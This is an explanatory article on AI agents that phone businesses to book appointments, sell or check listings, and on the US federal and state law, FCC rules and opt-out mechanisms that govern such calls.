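# How businesses can report, refuse and block unwanted AI phone calls

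## The AI calls businesses receive and the three remedies

An AI-placed call is a phone call in which software that generates speech talks to whoever answers. Businesses have been getting them since 2018, when Google introduced Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to book appointments for its users. In the autumn of 2026, Google expanded its service and Meta launched a rival, while several other companies were offering something similar. A garage or restaurant in the United States may now get AI-placed calls meant to sell it something, check its opening hours, book an appointment for a customer or defraud it.

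A business that doesn't want these calls can tell the caller to stop, block the calls, or report them. All three remedies are older than AI callers and developed largely in response to telemarketers who called people at home. They suit business lines less well, and how much less depends on who is calling and why.

### Why software rings a business

Sales calls are the most familiar kind. Someone selling card terminals to shops used to need either a large staff or a recorded message, which couldn't answer a receptionist who asked what the call was about. Speech-generating software can answer, and one seller can use it to run many conversations at once. In US usage, a robocall is a call that uses an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Since 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, has counted AI-generated voices as artificial.

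Other calls come from companies that want information for their own listings. Google uses Duplex to check shops' hours and stock. 9to5Google (2022) reported that Google had called more than 100,000 local businesses in seven countries before that year's World Cup final to update its list of places to watch the match. Google tells businesses that it avoids calling late at night or early in the morning, and that its review of a change to a listing can take up to five business days. These calls interrupt people, but the business also benefits, because customers who see the wrong closing time may arrive when it is closed.

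Businesses also receive calls made for a particular customer by a personal AI agent, an AI product that carries out tasks for one user. Google says it calls businesses to book appointments, check restaurant wait times, and confirm prices and availability, among other reasons. A user can prompt a call without explicitly asking for one. According to Google (2025), someone in the US who searches for a toy or a phone charger "near me" can tap an option to confirm that it is in stock and answer a few questions about the product. Google then calls the shops and sends the user a summary by text or email.

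In calls like these, the company whose service places the call (the calling platform) is separate from the customer who asked for it. The person at the till deals with both at once and may not know who either is.

Fraudsters can use the same technology. They can use a synthetic voice to pose as a supplier with new bank details, or as Google, now that shop owners expect automated calls about their listings. Google tells businesses that its automated calls won't ask them to sign up for a service, pay money or give personal information, so staff can use such requests to spot impostors. A cruder attack, called telephony denial of service, ties up the line with so many calls that real customers can't get through. AI speech could make it more effective, because a caller that can converse can keep an employee occupied for minutes, while a silent call would last seconds.

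### Who places the calls in late 2026

Google has been making these calls the longest. In 2019, its assistant tried online booking partners first and phoned the restaurant only if that failed (Fortune, 2019). Duplex had completed more than a million bookings by 2020, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*. It worked within narrow limits then, with a separate dialogue model for each kind of call. The current version runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models and takes requests in ordinary language, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026). A user can ask for a table by the window, or for a car service appointment that doesn't clash with their calendar, and the software can respond when the receptionist offers a different time.

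Two launches brought this to a wider public. The first was Call for Me, on 24 September 2026. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) describes it as an early preview for paying US subscribers with a Pixel 11 phone. Gemini works through the automated menus, waits on hold and speaks for the phone's owner, who can follow a live transcript and take over at any point.

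The larger launch came on 17 November. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that Tasks, the part of the app that carries out errands, was now free in six countries, with further features, including calling businesses, starting in the United States. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) put the app's audience at more than a billion people a month, but that figure is worldwide, so it is a poor guide to how many people will ask Gemini to phone a shop.

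In Woodward's example of such a call, he wanted an early Friday service appointment for the family minivan. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini found the two nearest dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Woodward also said that businesses can opt out of such calls, according to Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (2026).

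Gemini's calling feature is not available in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. In 2019 Google left out the same five states plus Kentucky and Texas, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted to respect state and local laws.

On 12 November, five days before Google's launch, Meta gave paying US subscribers to Muse, its personal AI agent, the ability to make calls. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists appointments, reservations and waiting on hold among the uses. According to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026), the cheapest subscription costs $20 a month, and Muse can call insurers and cable companies as well as restaurants. Keverenge also reports that Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's xAI, can call US businesses and consenting individuals, that the startup Instinct offers calls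 through a service named Concierge, and that Anthropic's Claude has no calling feature of its own for consumers but can place calls through outside services such as AgentPhone.

These products display different kinds of caller numbers, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to screen calls. Google's automated calls about listings come from a set of designated numbers. Call for Me uses the customer's own number, so the call looks like one from the customer. An agent that rents a line from a telephony vendor may show a number the business doesn't recognize.

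We found no industry-wide count of AI-placed calls to businesses. The Duplex totals are several years old and cover one company, so they don't show whether a typical shop now gets one such call a month or ten a day.

### What restaurants report

The best-known complaint comes from Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant in London, who takes reservations by phone himself from eleven every morning. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he recently answered a caller that sounded very much like a real person. Something seemed slightly off, so he asked whether he was talking to a bot. "Yes this is an AI booking process," it replied. Strauss argued with it and told it never to call him again, but admitted that this wasn't very satisfying because it didn't argue back.

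Faisal doesn't identify the AI that called. Meta had launched Muse in Britain that same week, but had announced phone calls only for subscribers in the US and only to US businesses, so another product or somebody's homemade agent is at least as likely as Muse. Faisal also doesn't say where Strauss gave the interview, so we have only one restaurateur's account, reported second hand.

Strauss doesn't seem to be alone. Kowalski's *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (2026) reports that restaurants in Britain say AI agents are phoning to make bookings. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes the agents as a new intermediary between hospitality businesses and their customers, and says operators are having trouble managing the requests.

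American restaurateurs have complained more loudly, but mostly about online bookings and long complaint emails written by chatbots. Barmann (2026) relayed these grievances from New York in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer, said that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. Faisal reported that the booking site Resy has banned bots after agents that can refresh a page thousands of times took every table at sought-after restaurants. These complaints are not evidence about phone calls, but they do suggest what a restaurant has to fear from them, since a wrong booking leaves seats empty whether it was made online or by phone.

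Some owners have responded by going back to the telephone. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, told diners they will find it much easier to get a prime table by phone. Strauss said he would get rid of online booking if he could. This may work for a while in Britain, but it could backfire in the United States, because Gemini calls a business when it has no website or booking form that can handle the request.

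These businesses are also unusual. A restaurant that could fill its tables twice over loses little by hanging up on a bot, but a half-empty restaurant or a garage with a free bay might be glad of the booking and not care who made it.

### How a business line differs from a home line

A business publishes its phone number because it wants strangers to call, so it can't easily keep the number private, ignore unknown callers or treat their calls as intrusions, as a household can. Google places its automated calls only to businesses with public numbers meant for calls from the general public. Nearly every shop meets that test, and anyone else's calling software can reach it through the same number its customers use.

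Businesses can't just stop answering the phone either. SevenRooms, which sells restaurants software, including AI that answers their phones, says 64% of diners call to book and estimates that 40% of those calls go unanswered during service. The company has an interest in such figures, but its explanation is plausible. Calls peak when the dining room is full and nobody is free to pick up, so an unwanted call at eight in the evening can make the restaurant miss a call from a diner.

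Each call also takes up an employee's time, while a customer using an AI agent no longer has to spend her own time calling. When Woodward's agent rang two dealerships at once, at most one of them was going to get the work. If a customer's agent rings ten garages for three minutes each to get a price for new tyres, the garages spend half an hour in total for at most one sale. A customer making the calls herself would probably get bored and stop after two or three, but boredom doesn't limit how many calls an agent makes.

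So a business can't refuse all calls from strangers, as a household might. Usually one person at the counter has a few seconds to decide which ones to take.

### Opting out, blocking and reporting

An opt-out is a request to stop calling. It takes the business almost no effort, but it works only if the caller obeys, and fraudsters will ignore any opt-out. A caller-specific opt-out binds only the caller who receives it. A do-not-call register is a central list of numbers that all covered callers must check and not call, so the business doesn't have to ask each of them separately.

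Personal AI agents add a difficulty because it isn't obvious who "the caller" is. When Strauss told the bot never to ring again, he couldn't tell whether he had refused one diner or every diner who uses that platform. His refusal may also have had no effect, if the software kept no record of it.

Blocking stops a call before anyone at the business has to deal with it. It works without the caller's cooperation, but the call has to be recognisable by its number, the pattern of calls around it or what the caller says to a screening system. Calls from Google's designated numbers are easy to block. With Call for Me, however, a business that blocks the number blocks the customer's own phone, so she can't get through in person either. Phone companies can catch some faked numbers with caller ID authentication, in which a company uses a digital signature to vouch for the number a call shows. The signature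 doesn't show whether a person or a machine is speaking.

A report passes the details of a call to a regulator, a phone company or a calling platform. It is useful only if the recipient is able to act and has enough detail to do so. Investigators can sometimes follow a call back through each phone company that carried it until they find its origin, a process known as traceback. But a call that only asks to book a table may break no rule, and then a regulator has nothing to enforce, however detailed the report is. A report also does not prevent further calls unless someone follows it up.

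The remedies tend to work best against the callers who do the least harm. A large company with a reputation to protect will probably honour an opt-out, may call from numbers that a business can recognise, and has an address for complaints. A business has none of these advantages against a criminal who changes numbers every hour.

### Who should carry the load

The simplest view is that every caller should honour a refusal, and a business should have to say "stop" only once to each. Others would make the calling platforms responsible, since one setting at a company like Google can cover every user who asks it to ring a shop. The owner would still have to find the right setting at each company, including companies she has never heard of. A single register that binds all callers would spare her the search, but it would work only with callers who check it. Some people would therefore rather rely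 on the phone network, where a carrier can stop a call without the caller's cooperation but may block customers' calls too.

The remaining view is that the business should hear the agent out, much as it would a friend ringing on the customer's behalf. A customer who is deaf, who stammers, or who works during the surgery's phone hours may depend on an agent to make the call.

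## What US law gives a business line

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US statute on robocalls, requires callers to get consent before using an autodialer or an artificial voice to call certain kinds of telephone line. A shop's ordinary landline isn't one of them, so it lacks much of the protection that people associate with the TCPA.

### The lines on the list

*Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the TCPA's main provisions, prohibits using an artificial voice to call a 911 line without the called party's prior express consent, unless the call has an emergency purpose. The same rule covers the emergency lines of hospitals, doctors' offices, poison control centres, fire services and police forces, as well as phones in the patient and guest rooms of hospitals, homes for the elderly and "similar" establishments.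 A hotel's claim to be "similar" looks weak, because all the examples involve people who are ill or frail.

Mobile numbers have the same protection. The statute covers any number assigned to a cellular service, whoever owns the phone and whatever they use it for. A plumber who advertises her mobile number can insist on consent just as she could for a private phone. The same clause covers any service for which the called party pays for the call. Read literally, it includes toll-free numbers, since the business pays for incoming calls, and perhaps internet phone plans billed by the minute. A business with a toll-free number may therefore have a right that a business with an ordinary landline lacks.

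Residential lines come under a separate clause, which bars callers from using an artificial voice to deliver a message without consent. The FCC can cut back this protection more easily, because it can exempt calls with no commercial purpose, as well as commercial calls that contain no advertisement and don't harm privacy. Someone who runs a business from home on the family landline may be able to rely on the clause, but would have to show that the line is still residential.

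Only one of the prohibitions on calling is written specifically for businesses. It forbids using an autodialer in a way that occupies two or more lines of a multi-line business at once. Unlike the others, it has no exception for consent. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment must use such a generator to qualify, so a system that only dials numbers from a stored list doesn't. An AI caller that looks up a garage on a map and rings it isn't dialling at random, so two such calls could occupy both of the garage's lines without breaking this rule.

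In 1991 Congress told the FCC to consider rules that would let businesses avoid artificial-voice calls they hadn't agreed to. But the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992), which first implemented the Act, described its procedures for avoiding unwanted solicitations as procedures for residences. A draft order with the same title, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), still summarises the consent requirement as covering residential lines, wireless numbers and "certain other specified lines or numbers". None of these covers the shop's landline. The 1991 instruction remains in the statute, though, so the FCC could arguably write a consent rule for ordinary business lines without waiting for Congress. The rule could cover booking calls as well as sales calls, because the instruction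 refers to the artificial voice, not the purpose of the call.

Where the consent or multi-line rules apply, companies can sue as well as individuals, because the law lets a "person or entity" bring a claim. A successful claimant recovers the greater of actual loss or $500 for each violation, and the court can triple the award if the caller broke the rules willfully or knowingly. A state attorney general can sue over a pattern of calls to the state's residents, and the FCC can fine the caller.

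### The duty to identify the caller

One part of the TCPA does cover the shop's landline. Congress directed the FCC to set standards for all artificial or prerecorded telephone messages, on any type of line. The caller must begin the message by clearly identifying the business, individual or other entity initiating the call, and must give a telephone number or address during or after the message. The system must also release the line within five seconds of receiving notice that the called party has hung up, which matters to a restaurant with one phone.

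If Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur who couldn't tell whose bot had called him, had received the call in the United States, the caller would have had to give a name and a number. It's less clear whose name the law requires when the caller is a personal AI agent, because the "entity initiating the call" could be the customer or the calling platform. Congress wrote the requirement decades before this question arose. A caller can also satisfy this part of the statute without disclosing that it is a machine. In July 2024 the FCC asked for comments on further protections against AI-generated calls, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025*. One proposal was that callers disclose their use of AI at the start of the call.

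The larger problem is enforcement. Congress created a right to sue over violations of the rules on consent and multi-line calls, and a separate one for the do-not-call rules, but none for a failure to identify the caller. If a shop gets an anonymous AI call on its landline, enforcement of the identification rule therefore depends on whether the FCC or a state attorney general decides to act.

The statute's ban on misleading caller ID also covers business lines. It applies when someone sends false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. That fits a criminal posing as a supplier, but not an honest seller or a customer's agent.

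### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), released on 8 February, the FCC ruled that the TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. Congress wrote the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in 1991, when a typical robocall played a recording, so a caller could argue that it didn't cover software that listens and replies. The FCC rejected that argument. A few weeks before the ruling, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call that imitated President Biden's voice.

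Under the ruling, a telemarketer who uses an AI voice needs the called party's prior express written consent unless an exemption applies, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). This consent is still required if an employee is on the call to control the voice and make it appear to be her own.

Calls with AI-generated voices remain legal, but callers must follow the restrictions that already applied to artificial voices. The law firm Wiley explained this in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a day after many headlines announced that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. The FCC decided what counts as an artificial voice but did not extend the restrictions to more types of phone line. On 9 February 2024, a seller could still call a shop's landline with an AI voice and without consent,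 as it could a week earlier.

### How much weight the FCC's reading carries in court

The ruling became easier to contest sixteen months later, through a case about faxes. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued the drug distributor McKesson for faxing it unsolicited advertisements. During the case, the FCC decided that the TCPA doesn't cover faxes received through online services. The trial court considered itself bound by that decision, so the clinic lost part of its claim.

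It considered itself bound because of the Hobbs Act, a statute on challenges to agency orders. The Act gives the federal courts of appeals exclusive jurisdiction to determine the validity of most FCC orders, and a challenger has 60 days to file, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025). Seven of those courts had concluded that trial judges must follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025). A company that missed the deadline, or didn't exist at the time, was bound by the FCC's reading when somebody sued it years later.

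On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the clinic. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Court held that district courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's interpretation.

A company sued over an AI call can now ask the trial judge to find that the FCC misread "artificial voice" in 2024. That argument will probably fail in most courts, because generated speech is an artificial voice in the ordinary sense of the words. The requirement of written consent looks more open to challenge. The statute asks only for "prior express consent", and the FCC added the writing requirement in a 2012 order on calls to mobile numbers and residential lines. A judge who interprets the statute independently could well decide that spoken consent is enough.

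Businesses can use McLaughlin too, as the clinic did, to challenge an FCC reading that favours the caller. They can't use it to get an ordinary landline onto the list, because the FCC's interpretation isn't what keeps landlines off it.

### The request to exempt political calls

The statute also lets the FCC remove protection by exempting calls to mobile phones from the consent requirement if the called party isn't charged, subject to conditions that protect privacy. On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to exempt political calls.

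The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes Club for Growth's request that callers generally, not just the group itself, be allowed to make noncommercial political calls to wireless numbers with an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to residential landlines. A caller could call a given line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list.

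David McIntosh, the group's president, argued that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update, which the FCC already lets companies send without consent. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Both spoke to the Associated Press for *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (ABC News, 2026), which reported that a decision could come as soon as late October.

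The petition was still pending on 20 October, the day after the comment period closed, and no decision has appeared since. The midterm elections of 3 November, which made the request urgent, have passed. Until the FCC rules otherwise, a political group needs consent before it calls a mobile phone with an AI voice.

McIntosh's comparison has some force, since it's odd for the law to treat parcel notices more favourably than political calls. But a parcel notice goes to someone who is expecting a parcel, whereas a campaign can call every voter in a state. For a business, the change would affect only its mobiles, because the TCPA already lets campaigns call an ordinary business landline without consent. If the FCC granted the request as described, a builder who takes jobs on her mobile could no longer refuse political AI calls in advance and would have to opt out of each campaign separately.

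### Sales-call rules and their business exemption

A second body of law covers sales calls, whether a person or a machine makes them, and it excludes businesses more explicitly than the TCPA's robocall rules do. Congress told the FCC to protect "residential telephone subscribers" from solicitations they object to, and allowed it to set up a national database of their numbers. The resulting National Do Not Call Registry, created in 2003, covers personal numbers but not business lines.

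The order that created the Registry also required all companies conducting telemarketing to transmit caller ID information when available, and prohibited them from blocking it (summarised in Federal Register, 2003). This rule covers calls to businesses, so a salesperson who calls a shop from a withheld number is breaking it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which includes do-not-call provisions and a ban on most prerecorded sales messages. Most calls between a telemarketer and a business are exempt from both. The rationale is that companies routinely sell to one another by phone and can protect themselves, though this is more plausible for a corporation with a purchasing department than for a hairdresser who has to stop work to answer.

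The exemption has never covered sellers of nondurable office or cleaning supplies, such as paper, toner and solvents. The FTC kept them under the rule because fraudsters had long phoned offices about toner, often pretending to be the usual supplier. These sellers must stop calling a business that asks them to, but they don't have to check the Registry before calling. A company that uses an AI voice to sell toner therefore has more duties to a shop than one that uses it to sell card terminals.

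In 2024 the FTC narrowed the exemption again. Telemarketers selling anything to a business may no longer misrepresent material facts about what they sell or make false statements to get paid. An AI caller breaks the rule if it falsely tells a café owner that her card terminal is about to stop working, but not if it calls every morning with an honest pitch. The café owner probably can't sue over the lie herself, because a private claim under the rule requires more than $50,000 in actual damages, so in practice she depends on the FTC or her state.

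None of this applies to a customer's booking agent. The TCPA defines a telephone solicitation as a call that encourages someone to buy, rent or invest, and the FTC's rule is also about selling. An agent booking a haircut is calling on behalf of a buyer. Even if Congress opened the Registry to businesses, a registered salon would have no grounds for a complaint against Gemini for trying to make an appointment.

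### One sales call and one booking call, on four lines

Suppose a company that sells card terminals finds four numbers in an online directory and has an AI voice ring each with a pitch. An hour later, a customer's personal AI agent rings the same numbers to make a booking. One is a shop's landline, one is the shop owner's mobile, one belongs to a doctor's office and one to a business with a two-line switchboard. Nobody has dealt with either caller before, the called party pays nothing for the calls, and the state has no rules of its own. Federal law then gives these answers:

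| Line | AI sales call | AI booking call | Who may sue under the TCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's landline | No consent needed | No consent needed | Not the shop. The state can, over a pattern of calls that fail to identify the caller |
| Owner's mobile | Written consent needed | Consent needed, but not in writing | The owner, or the state over a pattern of calls |
| Doctor's emergency line | Written consent needed | Consent needed, but not in writing | The practice, or the state over a pattern of calls |
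| Doctor's ordinary line | No consent needed | No consent needed | As for the shop's landline |
| Two-line switchboard | No consent needed, but an autodialer may not engage both lines | The same | The business, if an autodialer engages both lines |

The owner's mobile is the most contestable case. She never gave the booking agent permission to call, but she published her number so that customers would ring it. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly release their phone numbers have in effect invited calls to them, unless they have said otherwise. A calling platform would rely on this, and would add that it was calling on behalf of the sort of person she hoped to hear from. She could reply that she had agreed to talk to customers, not to an artificial voice. After McLaughlin, the judge would have to decide this without simply deferring to the FCC. The platform probably has the better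 argument on a first booking call, and a much weaker one once she has told it to stop. The card-terminal company can't use the same argument while the requirement of written consent stands.

She would also have to decide whom to sue. The statute makes it unlawful to "make" a call, and both the customer and the platform helped make this one. The FCC faced a similar question in 2015 about apps that sent text messages to their users' contacts. It treated the user as the sender when the user chose the recipients and pressed the button, and the app company as the sender when the app invited everyone in the address book with little or no input from the user. A person who tells an agent to call one named salon looks like the user who chose the recipients. Gemini picked the two dealerships itself when Josh Woodward of Google wanted his minivan serviced, which brings Google closer to the app company.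 A court could see it differently, but a platform takes on more legal risk as it leaves fewer decisions to the user.

Whether the statute protects a doctor's office depends on which line is called. It covers an "emergency line", and a number that patients call to move an appointment doesn't sound like one. But many small practices have a single number, which patients may also call about chest pains, so they could reasonably claim that it is an emergency line. If a court agreed, any AI agent that called that number without consent to book a check-up would be breaking the law, even if it was acting for a patient who can't use the phone.

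The multi-line rule now gives the switchboard little protection. A single AI call engages only one line, so the rule doesn't cover it. Two agents from the same platform, calling for different customers, could fill the switchboard, but the rule still wouldn't apply because neither found the number with a random or sequential number generator. The business would have a claim under the rule against an old-fashioned autodialer that worked through every number on the exchange and happened to hit both lines, but not against software that targeted it deliberately.

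### State law and the five states Google leaves out

Except on technical standards, such as the duty to identify the caller, the TCPA doesn't override state laws that set stricter requirements for calls within the state, or that prohibit autodialers, artificial or prerecorded messages, or telephone solicitations. Some states passed such laws long before AI agents existed.

Minnesota and Indiana have almost the same statute regulating the "automatic dialing-announcing device", which selects and dials telephone numbers and delivers a prerecorded or synthesized voice message. A caller may use one only if the subscriber has agreed to receive the message, or if a live operator first gets the subscriber's consent. Neither law limits this rule to homes, so a shop's landline in Minneapolis has protection that federal law doesn't give it. The state definition also fits AI callers better than the federal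 definition of an autodialer, because it mentions synthesized voices and doesn't require a random number generator. An AI agent that picks the nearest garage and calls it arguably "selects and dials".

Both states make exceptions, including one for messages to a subscriber with whom the caller has a current business or personal relationship. That exception might cover an agent phoning its user's regular hairdresser, if the user counts as the caller, but not an agent phoning unfamiliar garages. Federal appeals courts upheld Minnesota's law in 1995 and Indiana's in 2017 against free-speech challenges, but those cases concerned recorded political messages. A court might still rule either way on whether software that holds a conversation is delivering a "message" at all.

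Montana prohibits automated systems that dial numbers and play recorded messages for certain purposes, including selling, soliciting information and gathering data. These purposes are broad enough to cover a call that only asks for the price of new tyres. However, the word "recorded" may exclude AI calls, because a voice that composes its sentences during the call isn't playing a recording in the usual sense. The prohibited purposes also included political campaigns until a federal appeals court struck that part down in 2019. Nebraska and Louisiana also regulate automatic dialing-announcing devices, and Nebraska requires operators to get a permit from its Public Service Commission.

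These are the five states where Google doesn't offer its calls on behalf of customers. The statutes may be the reason, since Google cited state and local laws for a similar exclusion in 2019, but it now lists the five states without explaining why. California also restricts automatic dialing-announcing devices, and Google offers the calls there, so having such a law can't be the whole explanation.

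Businesses in these states can still get AI calls despite Google's exclusion. As Google words it, the exclusion covers calls made for customers and doesn't mention the ones Google makes to check a shop's opening hours. The exclusion also applies only to Google. If another company's agent calls a bakery in Omaha, the bakery has to rely on Nebraska to enforce its law.

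## Making each caller honour a refusal

A business that doesn't want to wait for a regulator can tell the caller not to ring again. This is still the cheapest remedy, and the FCC based its first telemarketing rules on such requests in 1992.

### The case for caller-specific lists

In 1992 the FCC considered and rejected two more ambitious schemes, a national database of people who didn't want sales calls and a special prefix for telemarketers' numbers that would let people block them. Instead it told each company to keep its own do-not-call list, in large part because of cost. The FCC cited estimates of $20 million to $80 million for the database's first year, and commenters warned that nearly a fifth of all telephone numbers changed every year, so the database would always be out of date. A seller who called only one region might still have had to buy the national list.

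Those objections are weaker now that software can check a number against a long list almost instantly. The FCC's other argument is more persuasive today. A database offers an all-or-nothing choice, whereas someone who refuses callers one by one can turn down one seller and still hear from another. A garage has even more reason than a household to want this. It may welcome an automated call from its parts supplier about a late delivery and tolerate one from Google checking its holiday hours, but not want a sales call about card terminals.

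Businesses can also opt out of calls without a lawyer. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) made this point when it defended automated opt-outs shortly before an FCC vote on its calling rules. It described them as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls on their own, and as an efficient way for small businesses and individuals to keep the calls they want.

With company lists, each business can still call once before the recipient refuses. According to the 1992 order, more than 30,000 businesses engaged in telemarketing, so refusing all of them, at one a day, would take 82 years. In 2003 the FCC added the national Registry as one of several options for avoiding sales calls, but it kept the company lists.

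### What the rules require of a caller

Section 64.1200 of the FCC's rules, reproduced in the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* as it stood in July 2026, requires a company that makes sales calls to homes to have a written policy for keeping a do-not-call list and to train its staff to use the list. When somebody asks the company to stop calling, it must record the request at once, stop within ten business days, and honour the request for five years. The request still applies if the person keeps buying from the company. If a call centre loses the request, the company that hired the centre is liable.

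A sales call that uses an artificial voice must also offer an automated opt-out. Within two seconds of identifying itself, the caller must provide brief instructions for opting out by voice or key press. When someone opts out, the system must automatically add their number to the caller's do-not-call list and end the call. Unlike a spoken request to a salesperson, this doesn't depend on an employee remembering to record it. A message left on voicemail must include a toll-free number that leads to the same opt-out. The FTC proposed a similar requirement in 2006 and later adopted it, and the FCC followed with *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012).

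Where a caller needs consent, as it does for an artificial-voice call to a mobile, the called party can withdraw it. The FCC said in 2015 that people could do so in any reasonable manner, and its *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) added this to its rules. A voicemail or an email could count. The final rule gave callers up to ten business days to comply, rather than the 24 hours the FCC had proposed.

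A shop's landline gets very little of this:

| Requirement | Shop's landline | Owner's mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Seller must keep a do-not-call list and obey it | No | Yes, if the number counts as residential |
| AI sales call must offer an automated opt-out | No | Yes |
| Called party can revoke consent | No, because the caller needs no consent | Yes |
| AI caller must give a name and a telephone number | Yes | Yes |

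The list requirement protects "residential" subscribers, and the FCC has only partly extended it to mobiles, so a plumber who uses one phone for work and family may have to argue that it counts as residential. The automated opt-out covers residential lines and those on the TCPA's protected list. The first "No" for landlines has one exception, the FTC's rule for sellers of office and cleaning supplies.

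The last row helps a little, because the telephone number that an AI sales call provides must let "any individual" make a do-not-call request during business hours. The rule also mentions residential subscribers, and it's unclear whether that limits the whole requirement or only the part about calls exempt from consent. On the more generous reading, a shop is entitled to a number it can call to opt out, but the company has no duty to act on the request.

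### One refusal, or one for every kind of call

The biggest recent dispute about refusals was over which calls a refusal covers. A bank may make automated calls to the same customer about a late payment, a suspicious transaction and a branch appointment. If she says "stop" to the payment reminder, her refusal could apply to all three kinds of call or only to the reminders.

In February 2024 the FCC adopted a broad rule, which became known as "revoke-all". Once someone revoked consent, the caller would have to stop every robocall and automated text that required consent, whatever the subject. The rule was due to take effect on 11 April 2025. Four days earlier, after requests from associations of banks and other lenders, the FCC postponed this requirement by a year. The lenders said they were having trouble changing their systems so that a "stop" sent to one business unit would reach all the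 others.

The commissioners then reopened the question on 28 October 2025 by adopting the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), which asked how to change revoke-all. The vote was unanimous, according to Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025), and came after the agency had cut planned changes to the do-not-call rules from the text. On 6 January 2026 the FCC postponed revoke-all again, to 31 January 2027, so that companies wouldn't spend money preparing for a rule it might abandon. Electric utilities had told the agency that they would need substantial money and staff time to modify their systems.

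The case for revoke-all is that a person who says "stop" usually has no idea how the caller sorts its calls. She would have to learn the company's categories to stop the calls, and the company has little reason to make those categories broad. But someone who is tired of payment reminders may well want to know that a thief is using her card. According to the FCC's September 2026 draft order, the American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62 percent of respondents were concerned that revoke-all would hurt them by making their bank stop all its messages, including fraud alerts. The association has an interest in that finding, and most people would be concerned if told that they might lose fraud alerts. However, the National Consumer Law Center, which usually opposes the banks on robocalls, also agreed that the rule should change.

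Its support depended on callers saying clearly that a refusal would cover only one type of message, and providing an automated way to refuse all of them. In June 2026 it joined the bankers and ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, in a letter to the FCC that included an option to revoke consent to all messages.

The FCC accepted the narrower reading of a refusal and left that option for later. The commissioners passed the order 3–0 on 30 September, according to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026). The law firm Wiley explains the adopted text in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. Revoke-all never took effect, and since 25 November 2026 a caller may treat a refusal of an informational call as covering only that category of call. If the call contained advertising or was a sales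 call, one refusal still ends all future sales robocalls from that caller.

The FCC is asking whether to require a way to refuse everything in one step, and whether to shorten the deadline for honouring a refusal from ten business days to seven. Reply comments are due on 28 December.

For a business owner who takes calls on her mobile, the new rule works well against sellers. The card-terminal company can't call back the next week to pitch business loans and claim that this is a new category. The rule works less well against a platform that calls to check her opening hours, then to ask whether she has a particular charger in stock, then to book a repair. None of these is a sales call, and the rule doesn't specify how broad a category has to be. If the platform treats them as three categories, she has to refuse three times.

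### When "stop" doesn't count

Callers used to have to accept a refusal made by any reasonable method. Under the same order, they may now choose one or more of three methods and ignore requests made in any other way, provided that they clearly disclose the choice in the call or text. The three methods are an automated voice or key-press opt-out during the call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, and a website or telephone number for opt-out requests. A caller that doesn't choose must still accept any reasonable request.

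Banks had complained that systems to recognise unpredictably worded requests were expensive to build, and other companies said employees had to process many requests by hand. One industry commenter accused some claimants of using ambiguous phrases that software would miss so that they could sue. The National Consumer Law Center supported the change too, as long as the chosen method was easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

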